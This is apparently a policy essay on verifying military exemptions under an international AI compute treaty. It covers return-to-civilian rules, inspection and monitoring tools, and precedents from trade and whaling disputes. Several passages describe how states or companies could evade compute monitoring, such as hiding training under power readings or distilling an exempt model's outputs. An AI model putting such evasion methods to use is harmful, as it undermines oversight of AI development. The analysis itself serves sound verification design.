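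In its 1998 defense review, the government limited future withdrawals to small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives. It also began publishing withdrawals, but the defense secretary, George Robertson, said the public would get annual figures rather than advance notice (Hansard 1998). Two years later, the government released a study of the earlier withdrawals, broken down by year, material, quantity and reason (Hansard 2000).

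The published withdrawals look harmless. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2018 from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2018* lists 25 notices for 516 kilograms of depleted uranium in shielding containers, plus four for grams of uranium or thorium. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025* lists 26 notices for 408 kilograms of depleted uranium, and no enriched uranium. The yearly number of notices has changed little since before 1998, and it is almost no guide to the risk. A treaty body should likewise publish each state's exempt FLOP as well as the number of exempt runs it declared.

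The recipients' names are no better a guide. An answer in Hansard (2000) lists Aldermaston, where Britain makes its nuclear warheads, among the sites that received material after the review, but the quantities were small and were for uses such as calibrating instruments.

The major powers would probably prefer a clause like Britain's for their AI training, because it lets a government act on its own decision after giving notice. But Britain adopted its 1998 limits voluntarily, as a policy that a later government could drop, and it had no obligation to give assurances about its civil material. Every party to a compute treaty would have such an obligation, so the treaty itself should include the limits.

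### What counts as return

A company could bring an exempt model into civilian use by selling it, training it further for civilian customers, or using its answers to teach a civilian model. The return rule should cover all of these:

An exempt model, or a model derived from one, enters civilian use when anyone other than the state's armed forces or a contractor doing defense work for them can run it or send it requests. A model is derived from an exempt model if its training started from the exempt model's parameters, or if its developer knowingly used the exempt model's outputs as training data or to score the new model's answers. Once either kind of model enters civilian use, the compute cap applies to it, and all the computation from the exempt run counts toward its total.

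Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a civilian model and includes answers from the example run's model in the training data. That is half the cap, but the rule also counts the exempt run's 10^27 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP, so the company may not offer the new model to civilians. The ministry can keep using the exempt model.

Unlike the principal purpose clause, the rule also covers a model that a company trained for genuine military use and later decided to sell. The rule applies to the sale itself, so the company's earlier intentions don't matter.

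The word "knowingly" protects developers who train on an exempt model's output by accident. A ministry might publish a report drafted with its exempt model, and any company that collects text from the web could then train on it without knowing. A company that had gathered millions of answers from a ministry's model could hardly claim to have trained on them unknowingly.

The rule deliberately leaves out one route, in which an exempt model helps a company's researchers write better training code. Those improvements could spread to every later model in the industry, and counting the exempt run toward all of them would be unworkable. The principal purpose clause still applies if a government and a company planned this outcome, but much of the benefit would probably escape the treaty.

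### Which kinds of return inspectors could detect

Selling the model is hard to hide because the company has to advertise it, and rival governments can buy access and test it. If the company says the product is a different model, it has to point to a lawful training run that could have produced it. Under a treaty that requires states to report civilian runs in advance, as the Scher draft does, that run should already be on file.

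The computation for further training is much easier to miss. A run of 10^23 FLOP would occupy 100 H100s for under 12 days. But the product still has to go on sale, and light post-training usually leaves most of a model's parameters close to their original values. An inspector who could compare the civilian model's parameters with the exempt model's would probably see quickly that one was derived from the other. The ministry might allow the comparison on its own premises if the inspector could take away only a yes-or-no answer.

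Teaching a civilian model from an exempt model's answers is the hardest to detect. Suppose the company wants a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so with 1.7 trillion parameters in use the job needs:

2 × 1.7 trillion × 2 billion ≈ 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is about 1,900 chip-hours, or $3,800 at $2 an hour. Models generate text less efficiently than they train, but even ten times that cost would be trivial. The text would fill about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. It would make up 0.002% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, and the civilian model's parameters would have no obvious connection to the exempt model's.

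A civilian model trained on an exempt model's output might repeat some of that model's odd phrases or mistakes, though a careful company would filter those out. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the transfer at the ministry, because an exempt model on a classified network has few ways to send text out and the treaty could require the ministry to record every large transfer. However, the ministry would be keeping records on itself, and under contracts like OpenAI's, the developer's own engineers would be working beside the users.

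### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of uranium in a submarine cannot also be in a power station. If a state declares 100 kilograms and inspectors find 90, they know to ask about the other 10. A model with 1.7 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.7 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Someone could copy the file for a company and leave the ministry's copies where it had declared them, and inspectors would find nothing missing.

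A mistake with a model is also harder to undo than one with nuclear material. Inspectors could seal submarine material that turned up at a civilian plant and resume accounting for it. But if a company published an exempt model's parameters, thousands of people might download them before the treaty body met, and an order to delete them would achieve very little.

Uranium that returns to peaceful use becomes lawful again once inspectors can see it, but a model trained above the cap stays above it. The return rule therefore amounts to a ban on civilian use of such models.

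Chips are much more like uranium, because inspectors can count them, nobody can copy them, and a government can lend a civilian data center to its armed forces and take it back. The accounting methods behind paragraph 14 would therefore suit the quota better than the return rule. If negotiators could get only one clause verified properly, they should choose the quota, even though the return rule does more to remove the commercial motive.

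### Releasing useful military work

A ban on civilian use could deny the public some valuable research. The US military funded GPS and the network that became the internet. An exempt model trained for battlefield medicine might be better at treating burns than any model a hospital could lawfully use, and withholding it would be hard to explain to patients.

The public can still get much of the benefit without access to the model. The rule restricts who can run an exempt model and what developers may train on its outputs, but a ministry could still run it and publish a burn treatment, a vaccine design or a list of software flaws. The ministry could also publish its training methods, which a hospital group could use to train its own model within the cap for at most $56 million. That model would probably be worse than the ministry's, but perhaps not by much.

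Some uses need the model itself, as when a doctor has questions about a particular patient. For these, the treaty body could test the model and then allow its release to named hospitals for a fixed number of requests. The chemical treaty offers a small precedent. A state must normally give 30 days' notice before transferring a Schedule 1 chemical to another state. The parties later agreed to accept notice as late as the time of the transfer for medical and diagnostic transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

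A general release could follow once lawful models had caught up. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a run at the cap would match the example run's model, trained with ten times as much compute, after about two years. By then the release would offer less to civilians and to anyone hoping to misuse the model. The treaty body should test whether lawful models have caught up rather than set a release date in advance, because a model trained for offensive cyber operations might still be more dangerous than anything civilians had. The ministry should also keep the parameters and let civilians use the model only through a monitored service.

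The developer should earn nothing from any release, including fees for hosting or adapting the model. In the hypothetical example above, the developer had to recover only $0.2 billion of its lost profit for relabeling to break even, and a few large hospital contracts could bring in that much.

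## Checking a claimed defense run and ruling on it

Other states need a way to test a government's claim that a training run is defense work, and they need an answer early enough to affect the run. Under the rules proposed so far, a government declares an exempt run at least 30 days before it starts. The example run would pass the cap 12 days after starting, so reviewers have 42 days to rule before anyone exceeds the limit. They could divide the time like this:

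| Days from the start of training | Step |
|---|---|
| −30 | The government declares the run |
| −20 | Last day for another state to object and say what evidence it wants |
| −15 | The government answers |
| −12 to −5 | Inspectors visit the site, if the documents leave a doubt |
| 5 | A panel rules |
| 12 | The run reaches the cap |

The five-day deadline for an answer comes from Scher and colleagues, whose draft also requires a government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days to answer.

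If the panel has not ruled by day 12, the run should pause at the cap. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so the government has a good reason to hand over its evidence promptly. A rival could abuse the pause by objecting to every claimed defense run. To limit this, the treaty could allow each state only a few objections a year and let a run resume after a 30-day pause, unless the government had caused the delay.

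An undeclared run needs much less procedure, because it is civilian by default.

### Evidence that reveals no military secrets

Most of the useful evidence is about chips, money and ownership, which a government can disclose without explaining what its model does.

A chip register lists who has AI chips and where. Scher and colleagues propose that each government register its large clusters, listing the type, number and serial numbers of the chips, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The register puts an upper limit on how much computing a run can use. If a ministry declares a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, the work should take about 23 days, and reviewers can ask what the chips will do after that.

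A register doesn't show what a run is for, however, and it may be incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had found the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site just below that size would reach the example treaty's cap in about four months.

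Inspectors can estimate the total computing used in a run from chip-hours and power records, then check whether the run was larger than declared. The estimate is most likely to be too low when a company splits a run between sites or leaves out the computing used to train an existing model that the run builds on. Reviewers should therefore ask for the training history of the model's parameters as well as the records of one data center.

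Contract dates help show whether the ministry wanted the model before the company planned it. A contract is good evidence for the government if it predates the company's first budget for the run, but not if it was signed the week before the declaration. However, the parties can add new work to an old contract. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement dates from June 2025, while the disputed clause about mission models appeared in a version from February 2026. Reviewers therefore need every version of the contract and its date.

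Obligated money is better evidence than a contract ceiling, but it can still mislead. Governments often commit money in installments, so a real defense run may look underfunded on its first day. A commercial run may also look well funded when the money is for other work. A payment schedule that shows how many chip-hours each payment buys would address both problems.

Reviewers should read the license and any side agreements, including options that let the company buy rights later, to find out who owns the model and who may sell it. They should also read what the company tells investors. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued for misleading investors about its plans, so its filings are harder to tailor to a treaty dispute than a defense contract is. However, filings are often vague about unreleased models, and a state-owned laboratory may not publish any.

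The proportion of specialized data can support a claim that a model has a narrow military use. Reviewers could estimate it by sampling. If a ministry says that 40% of the training text is sonar data, an inspector could pick 1,000 training examples at random and watch cleared staff sort them into "sonar" and "other". The result should be within about three percentage points of the true share. However, a low share proves little, and a company can produce a high one by repeating documents.

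Reviewers would also need to know that the examples came from the real run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that stores a short fingerprint of the parameters and training data at every update and links it to the previous record. The software then replays a few randomly chosen updates to check that they produce the recorded results. An outsider can later ask whether a particular document was in the training data without learning the company's methods.

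The largest model tested had about 2 billion parameters, compared with the 1.7 trillion used per token in the earlier estimate. The recording slowed training by up to 19%. If the example run slowed by that much, it would take 22 more days and cost about $106 million more. A defense ministry is likely to share the finished model at most, and outsiders can check less without the data.

Later commercial releases show what the company did with the model, whatever the contract said. If a much stronger civilian product appears soon after an exempt run, reviewers can ask which lawful run produced it, though better algorithms might legitimately explain the improvement. A company can avoid this scrutiny by delaying the release until nobody is watching. This evidence arrives too late to stop the run, but it should count heavily the next time the same company and government ask for an exemption.

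### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Documents may not settle the matter, and a defense ministry will not give foreign inspectors free access to a classified data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem with a procedure called managed access.

Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The state must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they may then stay for up to 84 hours.

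Within the site, the inspected state negotiates how much they see. It may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
- log off computers;
- limit chemical tests to whether a listed chemical is present;
- ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them;
- admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive areas.

If the state gives less than full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in some other way, so it can't dismiss every question by saying the information is classified.

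Much of this would transfer easily to a data center. Inspectors could count racks and read power meters with the screens off. Random selection would work particularly well because the racks in a large cluster are nearly identical. If 10% of the racks differed from the declaration, inspectors who opened 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that did.

The 108-hour timing would not work for training runs, because a company could easily delete its training logs in that time, even though it could not move 100,000 chips. The treaty should therefore require the operator to give the treaty body hashes of the logs during the run, so that a missing or rewritten log would be obvious.

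Scher and colleagues base their challenge inspections on the convention but change the voting rule. Their draft requires access within 24 hours, allows 20 inspections a year in each country, and lets both the accuser and the accused approve the team. But an inspection needs consensus in the draft's Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China as members, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. The convention's rule is much better for claims about military training, because a state should need wide support to stop an inspection rather than to start one.

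No state requested a challenge inspection under the convention in its first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a correct one might reveal a spy. Routine inspection has a much longer record. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University. A compute treaty with a few exempt runs a year should require routine inspection of each one, so that no government has to accuse another to get inspectors in.

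### What inspectors could establish about a run today

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could immediately count chips and install cameras if a state let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable," but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The instruments that might provide monitoring between visits are still experimental.

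A power meter can show that a site is training a model. Training alternates about once a second between computing, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results between chips, which uses less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a program that tracks this cycle as its timing drifts. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of training runs that operators were not hiding, with a 1% false alarm rate.

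Of the eight ways tested to hide a run, only varying the amount of work in each cycle by a great deal helped, and the program still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. In small trials, this method also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, hiding the example run would raise its cost from $560 million to between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion. However, the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

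A sensor on an individual chip can check a narrower claim, such as that a military site only runs finished models. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested such a sensor on one Nvidia H200. A probe recorded the current flowing into the chip while it did permitted work, and a program then flagged any current that looked different. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

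The method depends on a first recording that no one has tampered with. Adding 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm made it miss one kind of hidden training, and caused no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Inspectors would need to supervise the first recording closely and later test the alarm with known training. That training has to resemble what an operator might hide, because the compromised alarm still caught ordinary training.

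Measuring how much computation took place is harder than detecting training. The energy each operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work could be hidden on Nvidia A100 chips while the power reading still matched the declared work. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's maximum output in the declared format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. The figure fell to 5.9% under additional restrictions, including that inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions.

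That is a big improvement, but 5.9% of a large cluster's computing capacity is still a lot. At full theoretical speed, the example's 100,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 117 days. If the same percentage applied to them, a company could hide about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP beside a declared military run, slightly more than the cap. Power readings alone would not stop a company from training a civilian model on the side.

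Network monitoring could help detect the transfer of an exempt model's answers to a civilian one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data center. Inspectors would hold only the hashes, but they could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to anyone.

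If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching it with 3,200 random checks. If only one record in 100,000 was part of a transfer to the company, they would need about 300,000 checks for similar confidence. The device does not exist yet, and it would not detect an employee leaving with a memory stick.

None of these instruments measures a run's purpose, but the people working on the run know it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The three human ones are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical methods until much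 more research is done, but they consider the human ones nearly ready to use.

Human methods, such as interviews, may also be the most informative for checking a claimed defense run. An engineer can say who chose the size of the run, and a sales manager can say when the company began promising the model to customers. But both may be loyal to the company or afraid of their government, particularly if it is a crime to talk to a foreign inspector about classified work. The treaty should require each state to exempt such interviews from its secrecy laws, at least for questions about dates, money and sales.

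*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Part of that effort would be building a mutually verified data center for confidential checks. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, likewise argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. For now, it is reasonable to expect that inspectors with access could confirm that a declared run took place, estimate its size, and read the documents relevant to its purpose.

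### Would the Senate's oversight bill create useful records?

American law might produce some of this evidence before any treaty exists. In October 2026, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to describe their security practices, list who has access to a model's parameters and training, and report break-ins, sabotage and worrying behavior by their models.

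The companies would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

The access lists would help a treaty reviewer because they might show whether commercial staff could use a supposedly military model. The regular certifications would also provide dated statements made before any dispute. But the bill is meant to keep out spies and saboteurs, and as Vincent describes it, it would not require a company to record why it started a training run, how many FLOP the run used, who paid for it, or whether the company planned to sell the model.

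The 2025 agreements might fall outside the bill if the final rules counted obligated money, because their ceilings meet the bill's threshold but the amounts first obligated do not. The records would also go to the Pentagon, which is part of the government that would be claiming the exemption.

A related House proposal would produce even less. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, asks the Pentagon for security guidance that companies need not adopt and a report to Congress by July 2028. Congress could make the Senate bill much more useful for a treaty by adding four items to the companies' reports: each large run's start date, its total FLOP, the model it started from, and the share the Pentagon paid for.

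### Who decides: the trade rulings

Good evidence is of little use if the government claiming the exemption is the only judge of it. Outside review lets someone else reject the claim, but governments like self-judging clauses because they prevent foreign panels from ruling on their security.

The choice between them has been tested in world trade law. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms and supplies for a military establishment, or is taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations." For decades, governments disagreed about whether "it considers" let a state decide for itself only what was necessary, or also whether one of these situations existed.

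In April 2019, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* on whether it could examine a measure that a country defended on security grounds. From 2016, Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine a security measure. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed with Russia on that point.

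The panel disagreed with both. It held that a state decides for itself what is necessary, but that a panel can determine whether an emergency in fact exists. The state must also identify its security interests in good faith, and the measure must be plausibly connected to them. Russia won the case because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly related to it. The ruling shows that a government with a real security problem can win under outside review.

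The United States lost on similar reasoning in December 2022. In 2018 it had cited national security to impose tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum from many countries, including allies. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. The panels found that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminum was not an emergency in international relations, so the exception did not apply.

The US government rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs. It said the WTO had no authority to review a member's judgment about its own security, a position it claimed to have held for more than 70 years. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had lacked enough members to hear a case since the end of 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The appeal therefore left the rulings without legal force.

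A compute treaty could easily repeat this. If it let a state exempt any run "it considers necessary" for defense, the government in the example could exempt the run and refuse to discuss it. Adding conditions would help only if they were narrow. The trade agreement's wording on supplies for a military establishment covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly," and under similar wording a commercial model with one defense customer might well qualify.

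The panel in the Russian case divided the work sensibly, and a treaty could do the same more explicitly:

> The declaring state decides which military tasks it needs a model for. A review panel decides whether the state declared the run on time, is paying for it, and will control the model. The panel also decides whether the run's design and size are reasonable for the declared task. The declaring state has the burden of proof. If it withholds evidence on a point, it must offer another way to settle that point. If it doesn't, the panel may rule against it.

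A government would still object that a panel judging whether a run's size is "reasonable" is second-guessing its generals, but judges have made this kind of assessment before in a case about whales.

### Japan's scientific whaling

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling has an exemption that resembles a military one in several ways. Under Article VIII, a government may give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research," in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit." The convention's other limits do not apply to these whales. The exemption mattered little until 1982, when the members agreed to stop commercial whaling from the mid-1980s.

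Japan began its first Antarctic research program, JARPA, in the 1987–88 season, just as its commercial hunt there ended. It killed more than 6,700 minke whales under the program over 18 seasons. In 2005 Japan replaced JARPA with JARPA II, under which it planned to take about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the old target, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The stated aims included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modeling competition between whale species. The convention requires permit holders to process the whales they kill, and the meat went on sale in Japan.

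Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in May 2010, arguing that the program was commercial whaling under another name. Japan answered that the convention left such decisions to the government issuing the permit. On March 31, 2014, the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's permits did not fall within the exemption.

The judges accepted that a government has some discretion over its permits, but they held that whether a program is "for purposes of" research cannot depend simply on that government's opinion. They asked whether the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

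This let the court avoid ruling on Japan's sincerity. Australia had pointed to a senior fisheries official who told the Japanese parliament that the program was needed for a stable supply of minke meat. The court replied that a program can have other goals, but its research objectives alone have to justify its design and scale. Selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the program.

The court ruled against the program because of the number of whales it planned to take. Japan had doubled its minke target for the second program, even though its aims overlapped considerably with those of the first, and had started it without waiting for a final review of the first. Japan showed little evidence that it had studied whether nonlethal methods would let it take fewer whales. The court also found the reasons for the particular sample sizes unclear.

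The catches did not match the plan either:

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | About 850 | 853 in the first season, then about 450 a year on average, with a low of 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan blamed much of the shortfall in its catch on protesters at sea and a fire on its factory ship. But it also said it could still get useful results from the smaller catch, which suggested that the original target was larger than the research required. The catch was also almost entirely one species, which made little sense for a study of competition between species. By then the program had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on its data. Those papers used nine of the whales and did not address the program's objectives.

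The court called the work broadly scientific, but found that Japan had not designed and run the program reasonably for its stated aims. It ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and to grant no more under that program.

Japan said it would comply, and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then designed a new program to kill 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. An expert panel of the International Whaling Commission, which administers the convention, concluded that Japan had not demonstrated the need to kill them. In October 2015, Japan excluded disputes over marine living resources from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, which prevented another case like Australia's. It went ahead with the program that December.

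In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

### The same questions for the example run

The court's approach suits a claimed defense run because it doesn't require proof of anyone's secret intent. Suppose the government in the example declares the run as a project to summarize intelligence reports. In the earlier invented trials, a ministry that could accept errors in 15% of its summaries needed about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

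| Question | Japan's program | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Would a less drastic method work? | Japan had barely studied the alternatives | The ministry has not tried further training of an existing model |
| What justifies the size? | The target doubled for similar aims | The run is five times larger than the task needs |
| Did the work match the plan? | Few fin whales and no humpbacks | Defense money pays for prototypes and advice, not the run |
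| When does it end? | No end date | Training ends after 117 days, but the company keeps the model |
| What did it produce? | Two papers | Mostly a product for businesses |
| Did it fit with related work? | Little cooperation with other researchers | The company planned the run without the ministry |

The panel should deny the exemption for this run as designed. The ministry could apply again for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, if it paid for the run and kept the model. A government with a real need would probably accept these terms, while one that mainly wanted to help the company would lose interest.

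Drafters should depart from the judgment in two respects. The court could tolerate meat sales because the convention requires permit holders to use the whales, but a compute treaty has no such reason to tolerate civilian sales. Rulings under the treaty must also come much faster. Australia's case took 46 months, long enough for 12 consecutive runs like the example. Australia did not ask for an interim order, and Japan killed nearly 800 more minke whales before the judgment.

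Japan's second program also shows that a government can obey a ruling and then start again with better paperwork. After the panel rules against its 10^27 FLOP run, the government in the example could declare a 4 × 10^26 FLOP run for the same model the next year. The panel's order should cover any later run with substantially the same purpose or developer, unless the government presents new evidence.

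### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to count the run against the cap, as if the government had never declared it exempt. If the panel rules by day 12, the company stops at the cap and keeps a lawful model. Nobody has lost much, so the panel can be strict. Once the run is well over the cap, counting it only establishes a violation, and the panel needs another remedy for the model itself. It could order the company to delete the model, but inspectors could not confirm that every copy was gone.

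Barring release is more practical at that stage, since a company cannot sell a model widely in secret. In the earlier invented figures, the ban would remove most of the company's gain, as long as it also covered derived models and took back any profit already earned. The main drawback is that the government still has the model, and it may accept a sales ban if it wanted a military lead more than it wanted to help the company.

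Suspending the state's right to declare exempt runs, for example for two years, penalizes the government itself. Defense officials would lose projects because of a favor to a company, and they might resist the next such favor. But suspension also blocks runs that the armed forces need, and a government that feels less safe is more likely to leave the treaty. Suspension is best kept for false declarations and repeated violations, with the emergency exception still available.

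| Remedy | Who loses most | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the run against the cap | The company | Before the run passes the cap | Cannot undo finished training |
| Bar release | The company | Before sales begin | The government keeps the model |
| Suspend the exemption | The government | After a false or repeated claim | May push the state to withdraw |

Scher and colleagues list harsher responses, including extra monitoring, surrender of AI chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities. The responses are this severe because Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence. Threatening an air strike over an inflated claim about an intelligence model would be neither credible nor wise.

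### When a major power refuses the ruling

No treaty body can force the United States or China to delete a model. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the body could not rule against either country, because each could veto the decision. A treaty can at least bar a state from voting on its own case and make the panel's ruling final unless a large majority of the other members rejects it. The losing government then could not block the ruling by vetoing it or by keeping an appeals body empty.

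It could still ignore the ruling, as the United States did over steel. Several states, including China and the European Union, had answered the American tariffs with their own in 2018 without waiting for those rulings, and in 2023 a WTO panel found that China's retaliation also broke the rules. If a compute treaty does not specify how members may respond to a refusal, they will choose for themselves, and some of their choices may do more damage than the original run.

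The treaty should therefore list consequences that don't require the losing state's cooperation. Members could ban the model from their markets, refuse to sell the developer advanced chips, and stop accepting that government's declarations without an inspection. These measures would hurt, but perhaps not enough to deter a false claim. Suppose 60% of the company's $5 billion gain comes from abroad and every foreign market closes. The company would still gain $2 billion at home, twice the $1 billion cost of defense status in the earlier example.

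A chip ban might matter more, because a developer needs new chips every few years, but it would do little to a country that makes its own chips or controls the supply. The United States could withhold Nvidia's chips from a Chinese developer, but China could not do the same to an American one. China might instead restrict minerals that chipmakers need, which would spread the dispute to industries unrelated to AI.

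The last response is to release the other members from the cap by the same amount. If one state keeps a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, its rivals could each train one as large. A major power would take this threat most seriously, because it removes the lead that made the run attractive. But carrying it out would produce several oversized models instead of one, which is a very bad result if the treaty exists because such models are dangerous. Negotiators could require a delay of a few months and a vote of the other members, to give the refusing government a last chance to give up the model before its rivals start training.
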